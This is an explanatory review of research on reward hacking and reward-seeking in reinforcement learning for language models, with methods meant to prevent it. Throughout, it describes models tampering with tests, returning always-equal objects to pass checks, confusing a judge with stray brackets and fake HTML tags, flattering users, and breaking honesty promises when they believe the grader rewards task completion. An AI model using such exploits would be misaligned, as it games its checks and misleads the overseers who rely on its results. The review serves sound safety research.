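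The same analysis applies to the reasoning behind an answer. Two models may give the same correct answer, one by reasoning about the user's problem and the other by reasoning about the grader. Both earn the same reward, so which kind of reasoning becomes more common can depend on how often each occurred at the start of training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should influence which motivations a model explores during training, since the reward can only act on those that occur. The paper uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside the model that influence its outputs, not feelings.

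### Does a model trained on reward seek reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) draws a more general conclusion from how these updates work. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, or "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Many researchers had instead expected a sufficiently capable agent to make reward its goal.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are mostly about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. The robot may later learn what the button does. But computations aimed at getting the button pressed have never led to reward, so training has not strengthened them, and Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize the button.

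Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent can earn high reward without meeting this definition. Turner also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that seek reward. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants but did not produce animals whose main goal is to leave as many as possible.

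A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which do not plan with an explicit model of the environment. Value iteration, by contrast, calculates a value for every state and passes it back to the states that lead there, so a large, distant reward can affect an agent's choices before the agent has ever received it. Turner argues that real agents don't explore enough for theorems about algorithms like value iteration to apply.

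The essay advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and to focus on what training builds inside the model. Wrong rewards would still be a problem. If the robot happened to earn reward by hiding rubbish under a carpet, training would strengthen the hiding, whether or not the robot had any interest in reward. An early commenter on the essay agreed that alignment methods might exploit the imperfections of gradient descent, but pointed out that deep reinforcement learning does typically search for high-reward policies.

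Turner returned to the subject after language models began cheating on coding tasks. *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* explains that Turner had drafted a post conceding that some of the original predictions were wrong, then decided that those predictions had never been about specification gaming. On this view, the word "reward" in "reward hacking" causes the confusion. A model that alters a test has learned to do something that earns reward. This doesn't show that it would give up passing the test to get reward in some other way.

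This defence seems correct under the original definition, but it offers little reassurance about hacking. One commenter on the later post argues that models from GPT-3 to o3 have increasingly tried to "solve the task", and that "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, since it can include tampering with tests. The commenter doubts that o3 would interfere with its own reward signal if it could. But if the trend continues, reinforcement learning could become unsafe for much the same reasons as if models sought reward itself.

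The restriction to model-free training also doesn't necessarily exclude planning, because a network trained this way may learn to plan internally. Turner leaves open two conditions that apply to current language models. He acknowledges that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reasoning about reward more consistently than reasoning specific to any one task, and that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in ways he doesn't analyse. Pretraining data includes text about graders and reward models, so a language model can reason about them before reinforcement learning begins. Training can then strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher scores.

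### Which traits spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how common any trait becomes, including traits that the reward doesn't target. Let $s$ measure how strongly an output shows the trait, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is

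$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

George Price derived the same equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. The first term measures whether outputs with the trait become more likely. The second measures changes in the trait score of a given output, which can happen if $s$ measures something inside the model. The second term is zero if $s$ measures a property of the text itself, such as flattery.

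Suppose half of a model's outputs flatter the user, and an update makes these outputs 1.1 times as likely and the others 0.9 times as likely. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 = 0.05$, so flattery rises from 50% to 55%. If only one output in a million flatters the user, an update that makes flattery 100 times as likely raises its frequency only to one in 10,000. If no outputs flatter the user, the covariance is zero.

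Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions, with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When 75% or 90% of the suggestions in training were correct, two of three runs followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. At 50%, one of three did. At 10% or 25%, and without suggestions, the effect stayed near zero. A control model trained without suggestions reached 99% accuracy, so the task was easy to learn.

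This reward contained no error, but following suggestions was a shortcut that often earned it. The equation's estimates came within 0.016 of the measured changes. In another experiment, on 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model, the predicted and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98. However, the equation needs the probabilities from before and after an update, so it accounts for past changes and can't forecast a whole run.

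*Physics of RL* tries to predict when reward-seeking will spread, using a mathematical model in which each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or relies on methods specific to that environment. Reasoning about reward becomes more common while it gets more reward than the specific methods, and each approach improves faster the more it is used. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and the specific method improves slowly, or if it starts out no more effective but improves much faster.

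Training on more environments can favour reward-seeking over specific methods because reasoning about reward may carry over from one environment to another. Suppose 10% of what a model learns about reward-seeking in one environment carries over to each of the others, compared with 1% for specific methods. If the effects simply add up, training on 100 environments makes the model learn reward-seeking about 11 times faster, but specific methods only about twice as fast. The post's simulations suggest that reward-seeking can still prevail from a lower starting probability if there are more environments. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold fall in the starting probability requires multiplying the number of environments by a roughly constant factor.

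The result assumes that reward-seeking is more effective on average than specific methods and transfers at least as well. The post presents no experiments on language models. One commenter suggests adding a penalty for learning each skill. Reasoning about reward would then carry a lower total penalty if it could replace many specific skills, but training would have little tendency to favour it if the model needed those skills anyway. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the related possibility that training reinforces widely applicable patterns in more situations.

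In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues study more generally why some traits spread. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they report that it held across several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could test whether varied training favours reward-seeking. This matters because developers can't simply avoid varied training, which is also the standard way to make a model less dependent on the quirks of any one environment.

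### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows its developers whenever the grader and the developers agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used invented documents to create disagreements. The study took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training, and trained two copies of each. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of articles, memos and other texts, which described the preferences but not how models responded to them.

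The measure of reward-seeking is how much more often a model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader prefers that behaviour. The grader's preferences must conflict with someone else's, because in preliminary tests with only one set of preferences, models inferred that if one authority liked a coding style, others probably did too.

Most of the tests used choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

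In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it learned from any documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they drew attention to honesty. But the difference between the two beliefs' effects was nearly five times as large in the late version.

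Højmark and colleagues also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to hack rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained version. Learning to hack therefore seems to have made the model respond more to its beliefs about graders in general.

None of this directly contradicts Turner. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task, because it believes the grader wants the task finished, may not be willing to give up the task for reward alone. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, as how much a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does. This definition is probably more useful for studying reward hacking, since a model that adjusts its behaviour to the grader can exploit a faulty grader without valuing reward for its own sake.

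The result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The failed replication suggests that reinforcement learning need not measurably increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't show which part of o3's training mattered, because the two models differ in many ways.

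If a model develops reward-seeking, the rarity of individual exploits gives much less protection. The model no longer has to stumble on each exploit separately, because the same reasoning can lead to a different exploit in each environment. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues examined reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. If a model did this as often in training and found an exploit in 1% of those samples, a training step of 512 samples would contain one or two exploits on average. Training still wouldn't reinforce exploits that the model couldn't find or carry out, but a more capable model would miss fewer of them.

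## Steering training towards flat optima

An exploit that is common enough to sample and close to the starting policy may still differ from an honest solution in how sharply its reward depends on the parameters. Small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward at a flat optimum but lower it steeply at a sharp one. If exploits tend to be sharp peaks of the proxy reward and honest solutions tend to be flat, a training method that steers towards flat regions could avoid exploits without access to the true reward.

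### Why an exploit might be a sharp peak

The forum post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* gives an intuitive reason. Good writing depends on a complicated pattern of word choices, so using a few words more often shouldn't make a text much better. If such a small change raises the score dramatically, the model has probably found an error in the reward.

The post's method lowers the probability of the model's most likely next token when that token's estimated advantage is disproportionately high. The author tested it on GPT-2 small, with a reward of up to about 0.5 for positive sentiment but 1.0 for any text containing the word "Nietzsche". After ordinary training, 85% of outputs contained the word, compared with 26% under the new method. Scores without the bonus were about the same, so the method didn't make the outputs more positive.

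The author then looked for sharpness in the parameters, using a reward that added 1 for every "Nietzsche", without limit. Small parameter changes affected hacking and non-hacking models similarly, but larger ones lowered the hacking models' reward much more, especially when made to the last layer. This may partly reflect scale, since a model that repeats the word incessantly has more reward to lose. The author also doubted that a sharp peak in token probability space must also be sharp in parameter space, because the network distorts the mapping between the two.

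A one-parameter model shows what a preference for flatness could do. Suppose the expected proxy reward has two bell-shaped peaks, a broad one for the honest solution (height 1, standard deviation 1) and a narrow one for the exploit (height 1.5, standard deviation 0.1). The last row subtracts a penalty of 0.05 times the squared slope.

| | Honest solution | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the peak | 1 | 1.5 |
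| Reward 0.2 away from the peak | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Steepest slope | 0.61 | 9.1 |
| Penalized reward at the steepest point | 0.59 | −3.2 |

The penalty vanishes at both peaks, so the exploit still scores higher. But the penalty surrounds the exploit with a deep dip that a run climbing gradually from further away can't cross. If a run is already past the steepest point, the penalty instead makes it climb faster, because the slope shrinks towards the top.

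### From a small gradient to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues make the intuition mathematical. The difference in reward between two nearby parameter settings is at most the distance between them times the largest gradient on the line joining them. The reward is therefore nearly constant in a region where all gradients are small. A penalty on the gradient's size steers training towards such regions.

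The argument then moves from parameters to outputs, assuming a policy whose output is a point in continuous space, equal to an average output plus normally distributed noise of fixed size. A small change in the parameters shifts the average output. If no small change in the parameters lowers the expected reward by much, then no small shift in the average output does either, provided that the parameters can shift it in every direction. The argument also assumes that the proxy reward's slope changes gradually. Two similar outputs can then have very different scores only if at least one is far from the average, which is rare.

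Finally, the argument assumes that the true reward varies smoothly, by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Two outputs a distance $\delta$ apart then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If their proxy rewards differ by more than that, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. Ackermann and colleagues measure the error by how well the proxy predicts which output people prefer, using the standard formula in which the probability of a preference is $\sigma(\text{difference in reward})$, with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If a fraction $P$ of pairs are within $\delta$ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than $K$, where $K$ exceeds $L\delta$, the proxy's prediction loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

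$$2\,\bigl(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\bigr)^2 P.$$

For example, if the true rewards of two similar outputs differ by at most 0.1, people prefer the better one at most 52.5% of the time. A proxy that scores them 2 apart predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Each such pair adds at least 0.25 nats to the loss, so if one pair in ten is like this, the excess loss is at least 0.025 nats on average.

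The formula gives a lower bound on the error from sharp jumps. Removing the jumps lowers the bound to zero, but the proxy can still be wrong for other reasons, so this doesn't show that flat optima have accurate rewards.

Language models also break most of the assumptions. Their outputs are sequences of separate tokens, so there is no average answer with normally distributed noise around it. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between answers. "The answer is 42" and "The answer is 43" differ by one token, but one may be right and the other wrong, while two correct proofs may share hardly any sentences. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for instance in the model's internal representations. They acknowledge that the true reward in mathematics may still not be smooth, since it could be positive for only one answer. The theory therefore motivates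 using the method on language models but doesn't prove that it works, so the case for it rests on experiments.

### A second gradient at a shifted point

Computing the gradient of a gradient's size exactly is expensive. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, studied a cheaper approximation that needs only one extra ordinary gradient. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss, here the negative of the expected proxy reward. The method computes

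$$g_1 = \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad g_2 = \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta + \varepsilon g_1),$$

and then updates the parameters with

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left[g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)\right].$$

The second gradient comes from a point slightly further in the direction that makes the reward worse. The extra term is close to zero where the gradient hardly changes between the two points. Elsewhere, it pushes the parameters towards places where the gradient is smaller. The penalty is $\gamma/2$ times the squared size of the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

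In Ackermann and colleagues' version, both gradients use the same sampled answers. In principle, the shifted model should generate its own answers, but sampling is the slow part of training. In one setup, generating answers took 7.4 seconds per step, while the extra gradient lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. In a small test with one run per setting, sampling new answers for the second gradient led to worse policies than reusing the first set.

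The update is closely related to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced to help models do well on data they had not seen. SAM minimizes the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(\theta + \epsilon).$$

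At each step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. On the image-recognition dataset CIFAR-10, SAM lowered one network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%.

In the example with two peaks, the worst reward within 0.2 of each peak is 0.98 for the honest solution and 0.20 for the exploit. SAM maximizes this worst-case reward, so the honest solution becomes its optimum, whereas the exact gradient penalty changes only how hard the exploit is to reach. Evolution strategies with fixed noise have a similar effect to SAM, but they average the reward over nearby parameters instead of taking the worst case.

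Karakida and colleagues point out that when $\gamma$ equals $\varepsilon$, the first gradient cancels and the update uses only the second. This update differs from SAM only in how it scales the shift. Ackermann and colleagues set both to 0.001 in their mathematics experiments, so those results are also evidence about a simple form of SAM.

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applied SAM itself to reinforcement learning on mathematics, to keep answers varied rather than to prevent reward hacking. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, but this gain is smaller than the uncertainty in the comparison. Accuracy on a single attempt changed little, from 15.6% to 15.2%. SAM found a flatter region, since small random changes to the trained parameters raised the loss by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.44 after ordinary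 training.

Their analysis suggests that SAM makes common correct answers displace rare ones more slowly. "Correct" here means accepted by the checker, so it would include an undetected exploit. SAM could therefore preserve whichever is rarer, honest answers or exploits.

### Resetting the reference policy

Before testing an explicit penalty, Ackermann and colleagues studied reference resets, the periodic updates of the reference policy that DeepSeek also used. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, and usually reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one:

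| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a great deal in three of the four cases and made no real difference in the fourth. They also didn't consistently help DPO, perhaps because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

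In theory, resets are just equivalent to a weaker penalty. But for the smaller Pythia model, no fixed penalty strength matched the gold score that resets achieved. Lowering the penalty on the schedule that the theory implies helped, but not as much as resets. At about the point where the two methods should have been equivalent, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. In this case, the training path affected the true reward even though the idealized endpoints were the same.

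Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and the proxy reward rose. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the reward model predicted the gold model's preferences better. The next round then started with a more accurate proxy. Longer rounds generally helped, as this explanation predicts, but required more computation.

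The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The three quantities fell together in one kind of run, which doesn't show that flatness made the reward model more accurate. The explanation also relies on Barrett and Dherin's result for plain gradient descent, which may not apply to Adam, the optimizer used in these runs. Ackermann and colleagues themselves offer another reason why resets did better than a gradually weakened penalty: each reset keeps the policy close to the good region it has just found.

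### Penalizing the gradient directly

The explicit penalty did well in most of Ackermann and colleagues' comparisons. They first trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow everyday instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. None of the gradient-regularized runs in the table had a KL penalty.

| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
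|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers repeated the whole procedure twice more for the middle size, training a new reward model each time. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all three cases, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. But with the most accurate reward model, resets won 42.4% of comparisons and gradient regularization won 40.2%. The judge's verdicts also helped every method, because the researchers used each run's win rate on training questions to decide when to stop it.

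The differences were larger when another model graded the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers also trained with a rule that checked the final answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

| Training method | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
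|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems while the judge's scores rose. The smaller model learned to confuse the judge with excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. Its gradient grew when the hacking began, as the sharp-peak hypothesis predicts. Only the smaller model's figures are averages over several runs, but the gap between 1.9% and 67.8% is far too large to be normal variation between runs.

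The table also shows that plain training with a better reward, the rule, produced higher accuracy at both sizes than gradient regularization with the judge. Gradient regularization recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy lost to the bad judge. A small model trained with gradient regularization and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one trained without gradient regularization but with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and training took about the same time.

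Even the rule-based reward, which gave up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for formatting, could be exploited. Without regularization, the smaller model concentrated on the formatting points, which were easier to earn. With gradient regularization, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

On the harder MATH dataset, gradient regularization raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without it, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions peaked early at 15.2% and then fell to 14.3%. Ackermann and colleagues count this as a form of reward hacking, but it looks more like uneven learning, since the model was still earning its reward by giving correct answers.

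The most direct evidence for a link between flatness and the reward model's accuracy comes from another summarization experiment. With strong gradient regularization, the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's outputs fell below its value at the start of training. Neither a KL penalty nor resets had this effect. The reward model was apparently more accurate on the new policy's summaries than on summaries like those it had learned from, although the new pairs may have been easier to rank.

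Gradient regularization worked much less well on the summarization task where resets had done well. In a test of different versions with the smaller Pythia model, its best win rate was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a standard KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. The result was also sensitive to the strength of the regularization. Making it about three times weaker lowered the win rate to 48.7%, and making it ten times stronger lowered it to 47.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, but together they suggest that gradient regularization can't yet replace KL penalties or resets on every task.

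### When the exploit is flat

Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the proxy reward is wrong in a flat region, gradient regularization could lead training into that region and cause reward hacking. A small gradient would then be a false sign of safety. They did not see this in their experiments, but it isn't hard to imagine it happening.

Suppose a model writes programs, and an incomplete set of tests compares each program's output with the expected value. The model can make its program return an object that compares as equal to anything, one of the exploits in Beigi and colleagues' experiments. Once the model has learned this exploit, a small change to its parameters might alter the program's variable names, order of operations or even whole algorithm, and the program would still pass. An honest program is more fragile, because one wrong index can make it fail every test. The exploit would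 then be the broad peak and the honest solution the narrow one, the reverse of the two-peak example, so SAM would converge to the exploit even though the honest solution scored higher.

Flattery could work the same way. If a reward model favors agreement, thousands of differently worded compliments might score well, whereas a useful correction has to get specific facts right. Sharpness seems a better indicator of exploits that depend on strange, precise strings, like the brackets and tags that fooled the judge, than of simple, general exploits.

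*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* found that gradient regularization and SAM only briefly delayed hacking when researchers had deliberately planted a loophole. The true reward still fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data.

### Answers that a small change in the reward model would reverse

A related method looks for fragility in the reward model instead of the policy. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) estimate how easily the sign of each answer's advantage could flip. The sign matters because training reinforces a bad answer if it mistakenly scores above the group's average.

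A typical reward model converts an answer into a list of internal features $h$ and then takes a weighted sum of them. Let $A_j$ be an answer's advantage and $\bar h$ the average features of the group. Changing the weights by a total distance $d$ can change the advantage by at most $d\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$, so the smallest change that could flip the sign is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

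The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the amount of error in the weights to guard against and $\Delta_j$ is the smallest change in the weights that would flip the advantage's sign. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but one is at a distance of 2 from the average features and the other at a distance of 10. Then $\Delta_j$ is 0.25 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5. Training still reinforces the first answer but discourages the second, whose high score depends on unusual features.

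The method sets $\epsilon$ so that the sign reverses for a chosen share of each batch, which was 40% in one set of tests. Reversing so many signs makes sense only if easily flipped signs are often wrong. Ono and colleagues found that answers with a larger $\Delta_j$ did agree with the gold reward model more often.

On Reddit summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the method had a win rate of 60.0%, against 21.0% for ordinary training with the same weak KL penalty and 47.0% for the best competing method. Its final gold reward also exceeded the peak of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training at the best moment would not have matched it. The method won most of the other comparisons too, but with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model it scored 66.0% on summaries, slightly below ordinary training at 66.9% and well below a method that changes how the reward model learns, at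 78.3%. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which developers would have to estimate in practice.

The approach adds almost no computing time and needs neither a second reward model nor the original preference data. It doesn't require exploits to be sharp peaks in the policy's parameters, so it might catch some that gradient regularization misses. But it still needs a KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed when that penalty was very weak. It also can't detect errors that the reward model is confident about. If a reward model has firmly learned to prefer flattery, a flattering answer can have a large advantage that no small change in the weights would reverse, and training will reinforce it almost as strongly as before.

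## Restricting or changing the space that is searched

Both the gradient penalty that Ackermann and colleagues tested and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) still let training change every parameter in any direction. Developers can instead restrict the changes to directions that honest training has used, look for improvements by adding noise to the parameters, or leave the parameters unchanged and search for better prompts.

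### Directions learned from clean examples

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers, $h$, into another, $Wh$. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* examines the total change in each matrix since training began, $\Delta W$, using its singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

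The terms run from largest to smallest, and their effect on an input $h$ is

$$\Delta W h = \sigma_1 (v_1 \cdot h)\, u_1 + \sigma_2 (v_2 \cdot h)\, u_2 + \dots$$

Here $v_1 \cdot h$ measures how strongly the input contains the pattern $v_1$, and training has made the matrix add a proportional amount of $u_1$ to its output. The first few $u$'s are the main directions of the change. Earlier work found that they account for much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and that $u_1$ changes little as training goes on.

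The researchers compared the main direction at step 20 with the one at step 80, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a run without hacking and roughly 0.2 less in a run that learned to hack. In the hacking run's least similar layers, it was sometimes below 0.1. Ordinary training in this setting reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps, so hacking was probably well established by step 80, and the comparison doesn't show that the direction changes before hacking begins.

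The method first trains the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and finds the $K$ main output directions of the resulting change. It then replaces each gradient $G$ in reinforcement learning with

$$G_\parallel = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\, u_i u_i^\top G,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is $\sigma_i$ divided by the sum of the $K$ singular values. Suppose a matrix has three outputs, and the clean examples mainly changed the first two, with singular values of 3 and 1. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. A gradient of (2, 2, 2) becomes (1.5, 0.5, 0), so training can no longer change the third output.

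The test used a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and about 24,000 mathematics problems, with a loophole planted in the prompts. The researchers measured the true reward on problems without the loophole. The table shows the results:

| Method | Highest | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
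| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection onto 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two passes, the models trained without projection could no longer solve the problems honestly, while those trained with it kept nearly all of their gains. But if stopped at their best points, ordinary training would have scored 0.505 and SAM 0.525, so the main benefit of projection here is that developers don't have to work out when to stop.

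The protection may also be temporary. With one trusted direction, the proxy reward stayed below the hacking level for all 400 steps, but with five or ten, the runs stayed free of hacking only until about step 200. The batch settings seem to imply about 95 steps per pass, which would put the last column of the table at about step 190, just before that point. More directions give the model more freedom to learn both the task and the exploit.

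An exploit could get around the restriction in at least two ways. First, the method limits the output directions $u$ but not the input patterns $v$. A model has to make the same digits more likely whether it copies a leaked answer or works it out, so an exploit might need only a new input pattern. Second, if training passes the projected gradient to Adam, Adam's rescaling can take the update out of the trusted directions. For a trusted direction of (0.99, 0.14), a simplified Adam that gives every parameter an equal step would move along (1, 1), which is 37° away.

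The researchers call this a preliminary study, and it covers one model, one task and one planted loophole. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because the clean examples provide information about the intended task that none of the competing methods received. A fairer comparison would give every method the same examples, for instance by following the supervised training with ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers who have clean examples could also use some of them to measure the true reward and stop training in time.

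### Searching with noise in the weights

Evolution strategies explore by changing the model instead of sampling different answers from it. In the version that Qiu and colleagues scaled up to billions of parameters, each step makes 30 copies of the model and adds a different set of small random numbers, $\varepsilon_i$, to the parameters of each copy. Every copy answers the training questions, always choosing its most likely next token. The procedure standardizes the copies' rewards, much as GRPO does within a group of answers, giving scores $Z_i$, and updates the original model:

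$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

If copies with a raised parameter tend to score high and copies with a lowered one tend to score low, both kinds of copy push the parameter up. The method never computes a gradient through the network, which saves a lot of memory.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the quantity that the basic form of this method climbs. It is the average reward over the noise,

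$$F_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right],$$

where $F$ is the ordinary expected reward and $\sigma$ is the width of the noise. With one parameter, a bell-shaped peak of height $H$ and width $w$ (its standard deviation) keeps a height of

$$\frac{H\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

Suppose the exploit is a peak of height 10 and width 0.1, and the honest solution is a peak of height 5 and width 2:

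| Width of the noise | Exploit | Honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The honest solution scores higher than the exploit only when the noise is wider than about 0.17.

The effect grows with the number of parameters, because the reduction applies once for each parameter that affects the reward. If both peaks had these widths in ten parameters, noise of width 1 would reduce the honest solution's reward to about 1.6 and the exploit's to about one billionth. Directions that don't affect the reward cause no reduction, and a language model seems to have a great many of them.

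Ba and colleagues warn that too much noise can destabilize training and make performance collapse, while too little makes the method more likely to overfit the rewards it observes. Like SAM, averaging over the noise would also favour an exploit whose reward peak is broad.

### A test on short answers

Qiu and colleagues looked for reward hacking by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer concisely. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to the length of the shortest correct answer, so for "Solve: 3 + 5 =", any single character would score as well as "8". The table compares evolution strategies with GRPO using averages over four runs per setting, and it leaves out models that hacked the reward.

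| Method | KL penalty | Noise width | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | – | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | – | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | – | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | – | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies | none | 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies | none | 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

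With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes learned to hack the reward by answering with short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies earned similar rewards without hacking and stayed closer to the original model, although nothing in their objective discouraged divergence. A slightly stronger KL penalty also stopped GRPO from hacking, but its strength had to be tuned.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every token, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that happens to score well. The second is that evolution strategies need a neighbourhood of good models, which a single hacked solution usually lacks. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that noise in the parameters smooths a jagged reward better than random token choices do, but say this still needs direct evidence.

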